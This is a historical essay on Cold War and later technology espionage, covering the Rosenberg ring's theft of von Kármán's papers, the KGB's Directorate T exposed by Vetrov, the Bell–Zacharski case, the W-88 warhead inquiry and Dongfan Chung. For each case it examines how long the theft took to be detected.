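William Perl, the ring's aircraft specialist, worked for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. Famous Trials, a website on court cases, reports that NACA sent him to Columbia University for a doctorate and that he lived in the Morton Street flat while there. He became a trusted aide of Theodore von Kármán, the aerodynamicist who chaired the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, and knew the combination to von Kármán's safe.

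In 1948 Perl travelled from Cleveland to Columbia and took out 35 test reports, totalling 1,885 pages. *The Sobell Confession*, a 2011 Hudson Institute article by Usdin and the historian Ronald Radosh, cites FBI files that date this to between 26 June and 9 July. The reports' subjects included wind-tunnel tests of the D-558 research aircraft. Morton Sobell, an engineer convicted with the Rosenbergs, told Usdin in 2010 that he, Rosenberg, Perl and a fourth man had photographed the papers in Morton Street over a weekend. He said that on the Monday he and Rosenberg took the train to Long Island with a box of film that one man could barely carry, and gave it to the Russians on the platform.

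Perl had signed a receipt for the papers, so their owner had a record of what he had borrowed. The record raised no alarm because he was allowed to borrow them.

The FBI heard about the copying in 1951 from Jerome Tartakow, an informant who had shared a cell with Rosenberg. The Rosenbergs' defenders rejected his story for decades, including in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Sobell's account agrees closely with Tartakow's, but Sobell was 93 when he gave it, his memory came and went, and a 1983 book by Radosh and Joyce Milton had already made the accusation public. Spartacus Educational's *Vivian Glassman* also quotes Feklisov as writing that Perl had been inactive for four years by 1950. Even so, the copying probably took place, because Sobell, who had served 18 years in prison and denied everything until 2008, had little reason to invent another crime.

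By summer 1948 the codebreakers had been reading KGB telegrams for a year and a half. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) notes that an Arlington Hall report of 22 July 1947 listed the cover names ANTENNA and LIBERAL, both Rosenberg's, and that one message gave the name of LIBERAL's wife as Ethel. That summer the FBI was investigating whether LIBERAL was Barr. Barr had no wife called Ethel (his fiancée was Vivian Glassman), while the FBI's dossier on Rosenberg had mentioned an Ethel since 1941. It isn't clear whether the agents on the case had seen the message with her name. At about the same time, Rosenberg was photographing Air Force documents.

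The delay in solving the wartime thefts had therefore allowed a new one. Sobell said he kept supplying secrets until shortly before he fled to Mexico in June 1950. Air Force and NACA officials told a New York newspaper in 1953 that Perl's data had probably influenced the high tail of the Soviet MiG-15 fighter. That claim is disputed, and the papers from the safe cannot support it because the aircraft had already flown in 1947.

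### How the ring came apart

Greenglass confessed in June 1950 and told the FBI that Rosenberg was a spy, which no witness in its files had done. Agents arrested Rosenberg the next month. The KGB sent Glassman to Cleveland to give Perl $2,000 and advise him to leave for Europe, but Perl stayed. Perl was convicted of perjury but never of espionage.

| | The ring's wartime thefts | Von Kármán's papers |
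|---|---|---|
| First transfer | 1941 | July 1948 |
| First indication | May 1944, in an unread telegram | July 1948, a signed receipt |
| Recognition | Between summer 1948 and summer 1950 | 1951 |
| Identification | Summer 1950 | 1951 |
| Disclosure | 1950, in outline | 1983 |
| Detection lag | 7 to 9 years | About 3 years |

The discovery of the wartime thefts is hard to date. In 1948 the FBI was searching for LIBERAL, an engineer it believed had worked for the KGB, but it may not have known what he had supplied. Rosenberg delivered the proximity fuze later, and that theft took between three and a half and five and a half years to discover.

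### Was it a failure of imagination?

Usdin argues that the FBI and the army could not imagine American citizens spying on industry for the Soviet Union on a massive scale, so they treated communists as potential subversives and missed the spies among them. He borrows this explanation from the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that the government's most important failure was one of imagination.

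Some of his evidence points to a more ordinary explanation. One telephone call from Western Electric to the Signal Corps in March 1942 would have kept Barr away from radar, because the army had already listed him as unemployable. Neither making that call nor acting on the party records within a few weeks would have required any imagination.

These routine measures would have stopped Barr and Rosenberg without revealing what they had already copied. Somebody had to suspect espionage to discover that. Usdin has a better case on this point, though how good it is depends on the year.

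During the war, investigators had little to connect these engineers with Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union was an ally, and party membership was weak evidence of spying, since the county records must have listed many people who never stole anything. The best lead on the Soviet side was an anonymous letter in Russian that reached Hoover in August 1943. A formerly secret NSA history (1995) describes it as accurate about the KGB officers in America. The writer named Leonid Kvasnikov, who later oversaw Rosenberg's group, as the head of technical intelligence. But the writer identified only two American agents, neither of them an engineer, and also claimed that the KGB's officers were in the pay of Japan. The FBI evidently took the possibility of Soviet spying seriously, since it tried hard to find the writer, but nothing in the letter linked Kvasnikov to Western Electric.

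This excuse no longer worked after late 1945, when Elizabeth Bentley, who had been Golos's courier and lover, went to the FBI and named almost 100 Americans and Russians connected with espionage or the Communist Party. The bureau investigated 51 of the Americans, 27 of whom still had government jobs. Anyone who knew of her statement knew that American communists had spied for Moscow and that Golos had run them.

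Usdin's charge therefore fits the Sperry inquiry of 1947 best. The agents were investigating a communist engineer who had worked on military technology for three employers and had lost his job at one of them as a security risk. They probably knew nothing of the telegrams. The army told the FBI's liaison officer about them only late in the inquiry, and secrecy was so tight that Meredith Gardner could not tell even some of the analysts who worked for him that he was reading KGB messages. But the agents could have interviewed Barr's third reference, or looked him up in their own files, without the telegrams.

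### Barr and Sarant in the Soviet Union

By summer 1948 Barr had gone to Sweden to study electronics, and he later moved to Paris to study music. The FBI got his Paris address from the envelope of a letter to his mother. The day after American newspapers announced Greenglass's arrest, the Soviets sent Barr to Prague. The FBI did not ask its representative in Paris to find him until 25 July 1950, after Greenglass had named him as a member of the ring, and by then he had been gone for a month.

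Sarant was still in the United States. Soon after Greenglass's arrest, the codebreakers filled gaps in the May 1944 telegram and could finally read Sarant's name. Two agents visited him on 19 July. He let them search his house, denied everything through a week of questioning, and then evaded their surveillance and fled to Mexico with his neighbour's wife, Carol Dayton. Polish intelligence officers hid the couple for six months and got them to Warsaw through Guatemala, Casablanca and Spain.

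The KGB gave Barr the identity of Joseph Berg, a South African from Johannesburg, and Sarant became Staros. The two men designed military electronics in Prague and then, from 1956, in Leningrad. Barr's wife, whom he had met in Czechoslovakia, learned that he was American only after 20 years of marriage.

American analysts noticed the computers without knowing who had designed them. A Soviet propaganda magazine promoted one but concealed its designers' identities, and a classified 1966 CIA report ranked that machine among the most important special-purpose computers in the open Soviet literature. In 1972 a Rand Corporation journal described another as the first Soviet production computer that could fairly be called well engineered.

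The Jewish Press (2019) reports that the two men were identified in the Soviet Union decades after they vanished. Sarant died of a heart attack in 1979, and his obituary in *Izvestia* did not mention that he was American. Barr flew to the United States in October 1990 on a Soviet passport in the name of Berg, and was astonished that neither the FBI nor any other agency approached him. A year later the US government gave him an American passport and social security payments, and in April 1992 he voted in the New York primary.

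## The Soviet technology collection programme revealed by a KGB officer

Rosenberg's engineers mostly took what they had access to in their own jobs. By the 1970s, Soviet weapon designers could order Western documents from a list, and a department of the KGB would try to get them. Western governments had seen parts of this effort, but they only learned how large it was in 1981, when the KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov gave KGB files to French intelligence.

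The main American insider account is by Gus Weiss, an economist who advised several administrations on selling technology to the Soviet Union. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss (1996) recalled that a few officials had suspected the Soviet collection effort for years but could not document it. He was one of those officials and also proposed the American response, so he had reasons to overstate how wrong the doubters were and how well the response worked.

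### How Soviet designers placed their orders

In 1970 the Soviet leadership created Directorate T, within the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, to collect science and technology. Its officers in foreign cities made up Line X. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) traces the directorate to a KGB department founded in 1963. Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public paper that drew on Soviet records.

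Requests for foreign technology came from Soviet industry. In the late 1970s, for instance, three ministries wanted samples of the digital memory in American cruise missiles and documents about it. They sent their request to the Military Industrial Commission, whose members included most of the ministers in charge of the defence industries. The commission turned it into a numbered requirement, rated it "most critical", set a maximum price and assigned it to a collecting agency, which could be the KGB, the GRU, the foreign trade ministry or one of the East European intelligence services. Some requirements named the firm, or even the person, that had the item.

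The commission had about half a billion roubles a year to spend. It allocated more than 1.25 million for an American Mark 46 torpedo and over 50,000 for documents on the space shuttle's control system. The ministries then assessed the material they received, and the commission reported every year on how many requirements the collectors had met.

About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that arrived each year were unclassified, so much of the collection was not theft. However, companies or governments restricted some of the unclassified documents, and about 10,000 documents a year were classified.

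The paperwork gave the programme a weakness that Rosenberg's ring had not had, because someone in the right Moscow office could read what the designers had ordered and what agents all over the world had delivered.

### The clues of the 1970s

President Nixon's policy of détente, which aimed to ease relations with Moscow through trade and negotiation, brought Soviet specialists to American firms and laboratories from 1972. Weiss and a few colleagues began to notice odd things about these visits. About a third of one 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer industry got a visa to see a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, which left the Defense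 Department no time to object.

Other clues came from trade. In 1972 the Soviet Union quietly bought a quarter of the American grain harvest while listening to the dealers' telephone calls. The next year it offered to buy 50 airliners from Lockheed, which was short of money, if the company would build it a modern aircraft factory complex. It made Boeing a similar offer. Weiss thought the Soviet Union was playing the two firms against each other to extract technical data. The Commerce Department also discovered that Line X was buying an embargoed computer through a dummy company. Officials intercepted the container, filled it with sandbags and added a rude note.

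When he asked the officials who set intelligence priorities for help, they told him there was "no evidence" of a grand design and that this was "not usual Soviet practice". They also said they had "no sources", and "no requirements and no interest".

They had a point, because none of these clues, which Weiss himself called anecdotal, showed anyone copying a secret weapon design. The grain purchase involved clever commercial spying, and Weiss admits that the tour of computer firms was legal. The sandbag case involved an illegal purchase, but of only one computer.

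His case probably looks stronger in hindsight than it was. He lists Barr and Sarant's work in Soviet microelectronics among the reasons for suspicion at the time, but American analysts did not yet know about that work.

### Why nobody found any evidence

American intelligence officers worked from requirements, which were formal statements of what the government wanted to know. In the early 1970s there were none for scientific espionage or the loss of technology, so a CIA officer abroad had little reason to ask a Soviet contact about Directorate T, let alone recruit someone who worked there. Because nobody recruited sources, no reports came in, and officials could cite the lack of reports when they declined to issue a requirement.

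Weiss told the doubters that a thing can be true without evidence. That is correct, but it would support any suspicion. A stronger argument is that a lack of evidence counts against a theft only if somebody has looked where the evidence would be. Nobody had looked, so the officials would have heard nothing whether or not the Soviet Union had a programme. They could have tested Weiss's idea with little effort by telling a few officers to ask about it for a year.

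The best support for his account is the CIA's secret *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), which the agency's director, William Casey, sent to the Senate in October of that year. It says that the intelligence agencies had treated the matter as "a secondary priority, at best". Their only specific legal duty was to help the Commerce Department find out whether foreign suppliers offered the same technology. The Commerce, State and Treasury departments were responsible for enforcing export controls. Casey had become director that year, so he could admit his predecessors' neglect with little risk to himself, but the report also went through several agencies that had less reason to agree.

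According to Oleson, about 30 technologists, scientists and analysts from the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and elsewhere worked around the problem by forming an informal group centred on Weiss, who called it the American Tradecraft Society. When Helene Boatner, who helped Weiss set it up, first phoned him, she asked whether he knew about a Soviet computer delegation and said her managers would fire her if they found out she had called. Oleson's source is a magazine article that relied partly on Weiss's unpublished memoir, so Oleson's account doesn't independently confirm Weiss's.

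US officials had paid some attention to the problem. President Carter asked for details after the CIA began to report that Western computers were ending up in Soviet defence plants, and the agency assigned staff to the subject. In the late 1970s a former East European intelligence officer described how his side collected technology for Moscow by using dummy firms in Western Europe and recruiting technicians on business trips. The CIA mentioned him in its first public paper on the subject, published in April 1982 and reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). Some people at the CIA must therefore have known before 1981 that the theft was organised, although they did not know its scale and had not seen the Soviet orders.

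### Vladimir Vetrov and the French

The KGB sent Vetrov, an engineer, to Paris in 1965 to acquire technology. In 1970 he crashed his car while drunk and asked a French acquaintance, Jacques Prévost, to help him hide the accident from the embassy. Prévost worked for an electronics company and had ties to the DST, the French counterespionage service. Vetrov returned to Moscow, where he evaluated the material that Line X sent home.

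He got back in touch with Prévost in 1980 and offered to spy for the DST. From spring 1981 he handed over documents in a Moscow market by exchanging shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché. He never asked for money. Weiss attributes his motives to ideology, and Oleson adds frustration with Soviet life and perhaps a grudge about his career.

President Mitterrand told President Reagan about Vetrov, whom the French called "Farewell", at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981. According to Weiss, Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents, the names of more than 200 Line X officers in ten KGB stations, and more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. Oleson gives figures of 250 officers and about 4,000 pages. Four thousand documents could run to far more than 4,000 pages, but the names probably mattered more than the number of pages.

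The documents also included reports on how well the programme had done. Weiss writes that, according to these reports, Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. According to the Defense Department's 1985 paper, the whole programme met only about a third of its requirements each year. The two figures may be compatible, because unmet requirements stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requirements every year, they would have met 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of any one year's list after three years. The real figure would presumably be lower, since the hardest requirements would be left until last.

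The loss of technology may have become a top priority less suddenly than Weiss suggests when he writes that it happened "overnight". Casey's report answered questions senators had been asking him since earlier in 1981, and it announced a new assessment centre and a new committee. By then he also knew about Vetrov, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the Senate.

Some officials remained unconvinced. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997) quotes two former Reagan officials who had fought for tighter controls. One recalled that the FBI thought the losses were overstated, and the other that the case was "very hard" to make at the Pentagon. Both sided with Weiss, so the doubters may have had better reasons than these accounts suggest. The second half of 1981 is still the fairest date for recognition of the programme as a whole, about 11 years after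 Directorate T began work.

The KGB took between one and a half and two and a half years to discover the theft of its own files, and might have taken much longer if Vetrov had not committed a murder. He stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who had knocked on the window, and the authorities first imprisoned him as an ordinary murderer. Oleson dates Vetrov's last contact with the French to February 1982, which fits Weiss's recollection, while the magazine puts the stabbing in November. The KGB worked out that he was a spy some months later, from a careless letter to his wife in one account and with his mistress's help in the other. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1983.

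### The weapon and aircraft designs

The CIA's paper of April 1982 lists few thefts of whole designs. The clearest case is that of the C-5A, a giant American transport aircraft. Soviet aircraft designers, who could order documents and receive them within months, got plans and drawings of the C-5A early in its development. The paper doesn't date the theft, but the aircraft first flew in 1968, so the theft was probably at least 14 years old when the CIA described it publicly, and probably took place before Directorate T existed.

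In other cases the CIA inferred copying from similarities between Soviet and American designs. The silo for the Soviet SS-13 missile looked so much like the American Minuteman silo that its builders had "very likely" used American documents. The SA-7, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, shared many features with the American Redeye. Such evidence is weaker than a spy's file, because two teams of engineers working on the same problem may produce similar designs.

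The 1985 list is longer and more specific. It includes documents on the fire-control radars of the F-14, F-15 and F-18 fighters, the Phoenix air-to-air missile, the Mark 48 torpedo, the Copperhead laser-guided artillery shell, cruise missile guidance and the heat shielding of nuclear warheads. The Defense Department also reported that, by the Soviets' own estimate, the F-18 documents had saved them about five years in developing a radar, which it could hardly have learned by examining the radar itself.

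Neither list gives the date of each theft, so for most of the designs it is unknown how long the victims took to discover it. The 1985 paper does give the years in which a few agents operated. Manfred Rotsch, head of planning at the West German aircraft company MBB, worked for the KGB from 1967 to 1984 and passed it information on the Tornado, a European combat aircraft. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who supplied material on the Ariane rocket, was active from 1973 to 1983.

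Oleson credits Vetrov with ending both careers. Many of the documents Vetrov copied were technical reports still marked with the date and place of their theft, which helped investigators find the person responsible. But Rotsch kept spying for about three years after Vetrov's first delivery, perhaps because the lead to him was vague or the authorities were not ready to reveal what they knew. Oleson also credits Vetrov with exposing Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the GRU for some 20 years, but cites only Wikipedia for this.

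### What the Americans did with the lists

Western governments had good reason to keep quiet at first. Vetrov was still in Moscow, and a wave of arrests would have endangered him. Weiss also had a plan to exploit the discovery. In January 1982 he suggested to Casey that the United States supply some of the items on the KGB's list, altered to pass inspection and fail later.

Weiss claims that the scheme was a great success. In his account, doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and the Soviets never noticed. Thomas Reed, who was on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that sabotaged software had also caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. Oleson repeats the story but sets out the objections in his footnotes. The scholar Thomas Rid found no media reports from 1982 to confirm it, a former KGB official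 has denied it, and different versions date the explosion anywhere from April to the end of October. The American government has released nothing to confirm it. Weiss's article does not mention an explosion, which would be an odd omission if his scheme had caused one. The explosion is best treated as unproven, and the claims about chips and turbines rest largely on the accounts of people who took part.

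The CIA's public paper of 1982 described a "massive, well planned" Soviet effort but left out the Military Industrial Commission and its lists, probably because of the need for secrecy. The Western services then acted against Line X. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983, and Weiss counts about 200 officers and sources expelled or compromised in Europe. The Defense Department published the details in September 1985, after Vetrov was dead. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, complained that the United States was subsidising the Soviet military buildup (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

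### William Bell and Marian Zacharski

The programme also relied on Eastern Europe's intelligence services, which attracted less suspicion and faced fewer travel restrictions in the United States. One of their officers was Marian Zacharski, a Polish salesman who drove into Los Angeles on 1 February 1977, according to a book excerpt published by Texas Public Radio (2021). He worked for Polamco, a Polish-owned machinery trader.

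One of Zacharski's neighbours was William Holden Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft. Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) describes Bell as a middle-aged man with money problems who had been through a messy divorce and married a flight attendant 25 years younger. The two men became friends through a shared interest in sport, and their families later became friends too. According to the CIA, Bell first showed Zacharski a classified document to prove his credentials, and later passed him microfilm copies of reports at meetings in the United States, Switzerland and Austria. Bell received $110,000 over about three years.

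Bell handed over more than 20 reports. They covered the F-15's radar for spotting and attacking low-flying aircraft, a hard-to-detect radar for the B-1 and stealth bombers, the Phoenix and Patriot missiles, and a towed sonar for submarines. The F-15 radar and the Phoenix are also on the 1985 list. The Defense Department attributed those documents to the KGB and the GRU, but both passed some of their requests for documents to the East Europeans, so Bell may well have supplied some of them.

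On 23 June 1981, a month before Mitterrand told Reagan about Vetrov, three FBI agents visited Bell at Hughes. They talked to him for two hours and, after lunch, questioned him all afternoon in a hotel room. According to an excerpt on CrimeReads, one of the agents, James Reid, showed him a translated newspaper article about a Polish diplomat at the United Nations who had defected, and claimed that this man had given the FBI details.

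That may have been only part of the truth. The Brush Pass' *On the Mystery of Caribou, the CIA's Secret Agent in Polish Intelligence* follows the journalist John Pomfret in crediting the discovery to Caribou, a secret CIA source inside the Polish service. If Pomfret is right, Reid may have used a defector who was already safe to protect Caribou, who was still in place and at risk. Either way, the information came from the Polish side. Bell had been copying secret reports for about three years, and no account credits Hughes with noticing.

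| | The programme | Bell | Rotsch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transfer | 1970, the start of Directorate T | 1978 | 1967 or later |
| First indication | Early 1970s, from anecdotes | By June 1981 | Probably 1981 or 1982 |
| Recognition | Second half of 1981 | By June 1981 | Between 1981 and 1984 |
| Identification | From 1981, through Vetrov's names and leads | By June 1981 | By 1984 |
| Disclosure | April 1982 in outline, September 1985 in detail | June 1981 | By September 1985 |
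| Detection lag | About 11 years | About 3 years | Up to 17 years |

Bell's case became public within days because the government wanted a trial and had a witness. Bell pleaded guilty in return for a lighter sentence and testified against Zacharski. On 14 December 1981 a judge sentenced Zacharski to life in prison and Bell to eight years, according to The Washington Post's *Polish Spy Sentenced To Life Term in Prison* (1981).

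The Polish service had another source in California, an electronics engineer named James Harper, who sold documents on missile defence that he got through his girlfriend's job. The Defense Department dates his spying from 1971 to 1981. In September 1981 he met a lawyer, giving his name only as "Jay", and offered to become a double agent in exchange for immunity. Time's *The FBI cracks a case of missile secrets* reports that the CIA already knew part of the story when the lawyer approached the agency. Its source was a mole in Polish intelligence, who may have been Caribou.

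Zacharski served four years. In June 1985, on the Glienicke Bridge in Berlin, the United States exchanged him and three other Eastern bloc agents for 25 prisoners from East German and Polish jails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Swaps 4 Spies for 25 Jailed in East Bloc* (1985).

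## The W-88 warhead and the Boeing engineer Dongfan Chung

Western investigators learned from Vetrov's files what the KGB had stolen and often who had supplied it. A Chinese document that reached the CIA in 1995 contained secrets of the W-88, the most advanced nuclear warhead in the American arsenal, but apparently no clue to how China had got them, and the United States has never publicly named a thief. In 2006, FBI agents searching another man's home found a letter to Dongfan Chung, an aerospace engineer who had been supplying China with technical papers since the 1980s.

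### The document from the walk-in

The W-88, which Trident II submarine missiles carry, is small for its power. It fits into a cone less than six feet tall and 22 inches across at the base. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, puts its yield at about 500 kilotons, some 30 times that of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. China's warheads of the late 1970s were large and heavy, roughly like American designs of the 1950s.

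Between 1992 and 1996 China carried out a series of nuclear tests, apparently to develop smaller warheads. The tests led some American intelligence analysts to suspect that China had used stolen designs, according to *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, a chapter in the 1999 report of a House of Representatives select committee chaired by Christopher Cox. The tests were weak evidence, because Chinese physicists could have worked out how to build a small warhead themselves.

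Better evidence arrived in 1995, when a "walk-in", someone who offers to spy without earlier contact, gave the CIA an official Chinese document classified "Secret". It contained design information on the W-88 and technical information on five other American warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* describes him as a Chinese official who handed a chart and drawings to American diplomats, apparently in Taiwan. The material showed that the W-88's primary, the fission explosive that sets off the rest of the weapon, is egg-shaped rather than spherical, which saves space. It did not include blueprints of the warhead, according to *The Politics of Nuclear Espionage* (Wise, 1999).

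The document dated from 1988, so China presumably had the W-88 information by then, but nobody has established how much earlier China obtained it. The American intelligence agencies' damage assessment of April 1999 found that China had started an ambitious effort to collect nuclear weapons technology from the United States by the late 1970s. It also judged that China probably became more interested in small warheads in the 1980s, when it began to worry that its missiles might not survive a first strike (reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*). The loss therefore most likely happened in the 1980s, and it took at least seven years to discover.

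In 1996 the CIA concluded that the walk-in was a double agent working for China's Ministry of State Security. The analysts who reviewed the document still judged that it contained American design information. They could compare it with the real W-88, so they did not have to trust the walk-in. They could not check the document's date this way, and Chinese intelligence could have chosen it.

The Cox committee mentions speculation that China wanted to advertise how far its weapons programme had come. If the CIA was right about the walk-in, the delay of seven years or more depended mainly on when China chose to reveal the theft, whatever its motive, and is weak evidence of how good American counterintelligence was.

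### Why the inquiry settled on Wen Ho Lee

The Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, convened a panel of scientists in 1995 to assess developments in China's weapons programme. The panel judged that there had been a "limited compromise" of classified weapons data. But department officials gave the FBI an inaccurate account of this finding, according to the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report on the Handling of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Investigation* (2000), a Justice Department study led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows. Censors removed much of the detail from the published report, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the department got wrong.

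To find a suspect, the department compared the people who had worked on the W-88 with those who had travelled to China or dealt with Chinese scientists. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist in the Los Alamos division that handled warhead designs and computer codes, was on both lists. The Cox committee says he became a suspect in spring 1995. His name appears in the department's records of the matter by that June, before the formal inquiry began. The inquiry ended with Lee and his wife, Sylvia, as the only suspects.

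This method would have produced a suspect even if the leak had not come from Los Alamos. MI5 could choose between Fuchs and Peierls because a telegram described a trip to Chicago that only one of them had made. The walk-in's document had no comparable detail about the source. An official told the Los Angeles Times that the W-88 information also appeared in a classified booklet kept on navy ships and at air force bases, and could have come from "thousands of places in the U.S. government". The department had dismissed other suspects and possible sites without good reason.

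Investigators did have grounds for concern about Lee, though none showed that he had given away the W-88 design. The FBI had investigated him from 1982 to 1984 but never formally passed on some damaging information that might have lost him his security clearance. According to E-International Relations, a Chinese scientist, Dr. Hu, credited Lee with software and calculations on hydrodynamics that had greatly helped China. Hydrodynamics, the physics of fluids, matters in warhead design because metals flow under the pressure of an explosion.

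Gehrke (2001), in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review*, reported for the Associated Press that the review found Lee had not been singled out because of his ethnicity, as many people have suspected and two other government officials had asserted. According to the review, the department already regarded Lee as a prime candidate and wrongly ruled out others. That explains the choice of Lee without racial bias, but a search that starts with contacts in China will tend to pick out scientists who speak Chinese and have colleagues there.

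### What the FBI missed while it investigated Lee

In April 1994, more than a year before the W-88 inquiry, the FBI's Albuquerque office opened a preliminary inquiry into Lee over a separate incident. It extended the inquiry five times but did very little work on it. The agent gathered records of Lee's 1986 and 1988 trips to China and asked that other FBI sources be questioned, but did not find out what Lee worked on or look at his computer.

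At that time, Lee was moving secret nuclear weapons data from the laboratory's classified computer system to its open one. The FBI did not learn of this for another five years.

In July 1995, FBI headquarters told its Albuquerque office to open a file on the possible compromise of the W-88. The allegation should have made the bureau more interested in Lee, but the office suspended its inquiry into him while it waited for the Energy Department to identify a suspect. Nobody at the FBI investigated him for the next 12 months. In May 1996 the department sent its formal report naming the Lees, and the bureau opened a full investigation.

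The FBI assigned a single agent to the case, who also had other work. For much of the next three years the case was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence programme, which itself ranked near the bottom of the office's priorities. In summer 1997 the FBI sought a secret surveillance order, but Justice Department lawyers refused to take the application to court. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the application had met the legal standard, but that it repeated the Energy Department's misstatements, so nobody who knew the truth could properly have submitted it.

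According to the review, the FBI did not need such an order to look at Lee's office computer, because he had no reasonable expectation of privacy there. Poor legal advice and muddled communication with the Energy Department kept agents from looking at it.

The FBI also insisted at first that Lee keep his access to secrets, for fear of alerting him. In August 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told the department that the investigation should no longer affect its decision about Lee's access, but the department left his access unchanged until December 1998. In the meantime he could enter a vault containing 50,000 classified documents, and in 1997 he copied some of the most valuable weapons data onto a tape.

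On 5 March 1999 Lee signed a form allowing the FBI to search his office, which finally led to the discovery of the copying. The New York Times published its article on the W-88 the next day. On 7 March agents interrogated him again and made threatening references to electrocution.

Prosecutors charged Lee with mishandling classified information but not with espionage, and he pleaded guilty in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). China Daily (2001) quotes Bellows's conclusion about the slow pace of the case, that the FBI could have been investigating in 1996 what it was investigating in 2000. Nobody showed that the files Lee copied had reached China, so his copying does not count as a theft by a foreign state. Still, the laboratory and the FBI took about five years to notice that an employee under suspicion was moving weapons data to an open computer system.

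### How much China obtained, and from where

The Cox committee, which took the most alarming view, concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven warheads, including every one deployed on American intercontinental missiles, and that the weapons laboratories were "almost certainly" still penetrated. Presumably six of the warheads were those in the walk-in's document and the seventh was the W-70, whose design information China had taken from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in the late 1970s.

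The intelligence agencies were more cautious. Their damage assessment confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably speeded up its programme. But a senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the experts could not determine how much China had stolen or in what form. It might have acquired documents or picked up secrets that American scientists let slip at conferences. It had also learned from the press, declassified reports and its own research.

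A secret can leak even when there is no spy to find. The Cox committee describes an American scientist who was lecturing in China when his hosts pressed him to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. He knew the answer was classified, so he offered an analogy instead. He saw at once that they had understood it and that he had said too much.

Scholars criticised the committee's report. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), an assessment published at Stanford University, includes a chapter by Wolfgang Panofsky criticising the theft allegations. The committee makes a stronger case that a leak occurred than it does about the leak's size, because American analysts recognised their own design in the document but could not measure what else China possessed.

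In 2006, eleven years after the CIA received the document, the official estimate of the loss still ranged from part of the design to all of it. That year the Energy Department declassified the statement that China had obtained some secret information on the W-88, "and perhaps the complete W88 design". The department then classified the memorandum authorising the declassification and released it only after a review in 2011, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification Declassified* (2012).

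Investigators also looked for the source too narrowly. By January 1999 neither the Energy Department nor the FBI had opened an inquiry into the loss of information on the other five warheads in the document, even though someone with access to all six might have been easier to find than someone with access to one. The FBI widened its search later in 1999, and by the end of 2000 it was looking at the Pentagon and weapons contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it had still not solved the case.

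Two other thefts from the laboratories had very different delays. The government learned of the W-70 theft only a few months after it happened, though the Cox committee does not explain how. Peter Lee (no relation to the W-88 suspect, as far as is known) described secret work on miniature nuclear fusion explosions during a lecture in China in 1985. The FBI investigated him for much of the 1990s without finding incriminating evidence. He confessed in 1997, 12 years after the lecture, during six hostile interviews.

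### Chung's contacts with China

Dongfan "Greg" Chung was born in China in 1936, became an American citizen in 1972 and spent nearly all his career at Boeing and Rockwell, whose space division Boeing bought in 1996. He mostly calculated stresses on the front of the space shuttle's fuselage. He held a secret clearance from 1973 to 2002.

Carney (2009), in *United States v. Chung*, the trial court's judgment, found that Chung had been a Chinese agent for over 30 years. Graber (2011), in *United States v. Chung*, upheld the convictions on appeal but was more cautious about the early years. The oldest dated letter, from 1979, shows Chung sending a professor in Harbin some graduate course materials, a book and magazine articles. No evidence suggested that he had sent this professor anything that was not publicly available.

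The better starting date is 1985, when Chung arranged a "technical exchange" with a manager at a Chinese state aviation company who wanted information on aircraft and armed helicopters. Chung also offered information on the space shuttle, which he acknowledged was secret. He travelled to China that summer, and on 14 July an aircraft factory in Nanchang gave him a list of more than 45 technical questions. After his return, he sent answers to the questions he had not dealt with in China. He also supplied 27 manuals through a Chinese consul in San Francisco, 24 of them from the Rockwell division that built the B-1 bomber.

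Chung next corresponded with Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation ministry. On 2 May 1987 Gu wrote asking for help with airliner design and the shuttle. He suggested meeting in Guangzhou, offered to pay for the trip and proposed cover stories, including an invitation to Chung's wife from an art academy. He also wrote that Chung could send information through Chi Mak, an engineer in California, and called this channel "much safer than others", but it later led to Chung's exposure.

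### The letter in Chi Mak's home

In 2005 the FBI was investigating Mak, who worked for a naval contractor, for passing naval technology to China. Agents searched his home that October and found Chung's contact details in his address books. They interviewed Chung on 24 April 2006, and he said Gu was an exchange scholar who had introduced him to Mak in 1992.

In June 2006, agents searched Mak's home a second time and found Gu's 1987 letter, which thanked Chung for earlier information and mentioned Mak by name. They also found an unaddressed list of requests for aircraft technology. Mak had no access to that technology, so the agents suspected the list was meant for Chung.

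The discovery took a lot of luck. Gu's letter was 19 years old, and Mak could have thrown it away at any time. Agents had also missed it, or failed to see its importance, in the first search.

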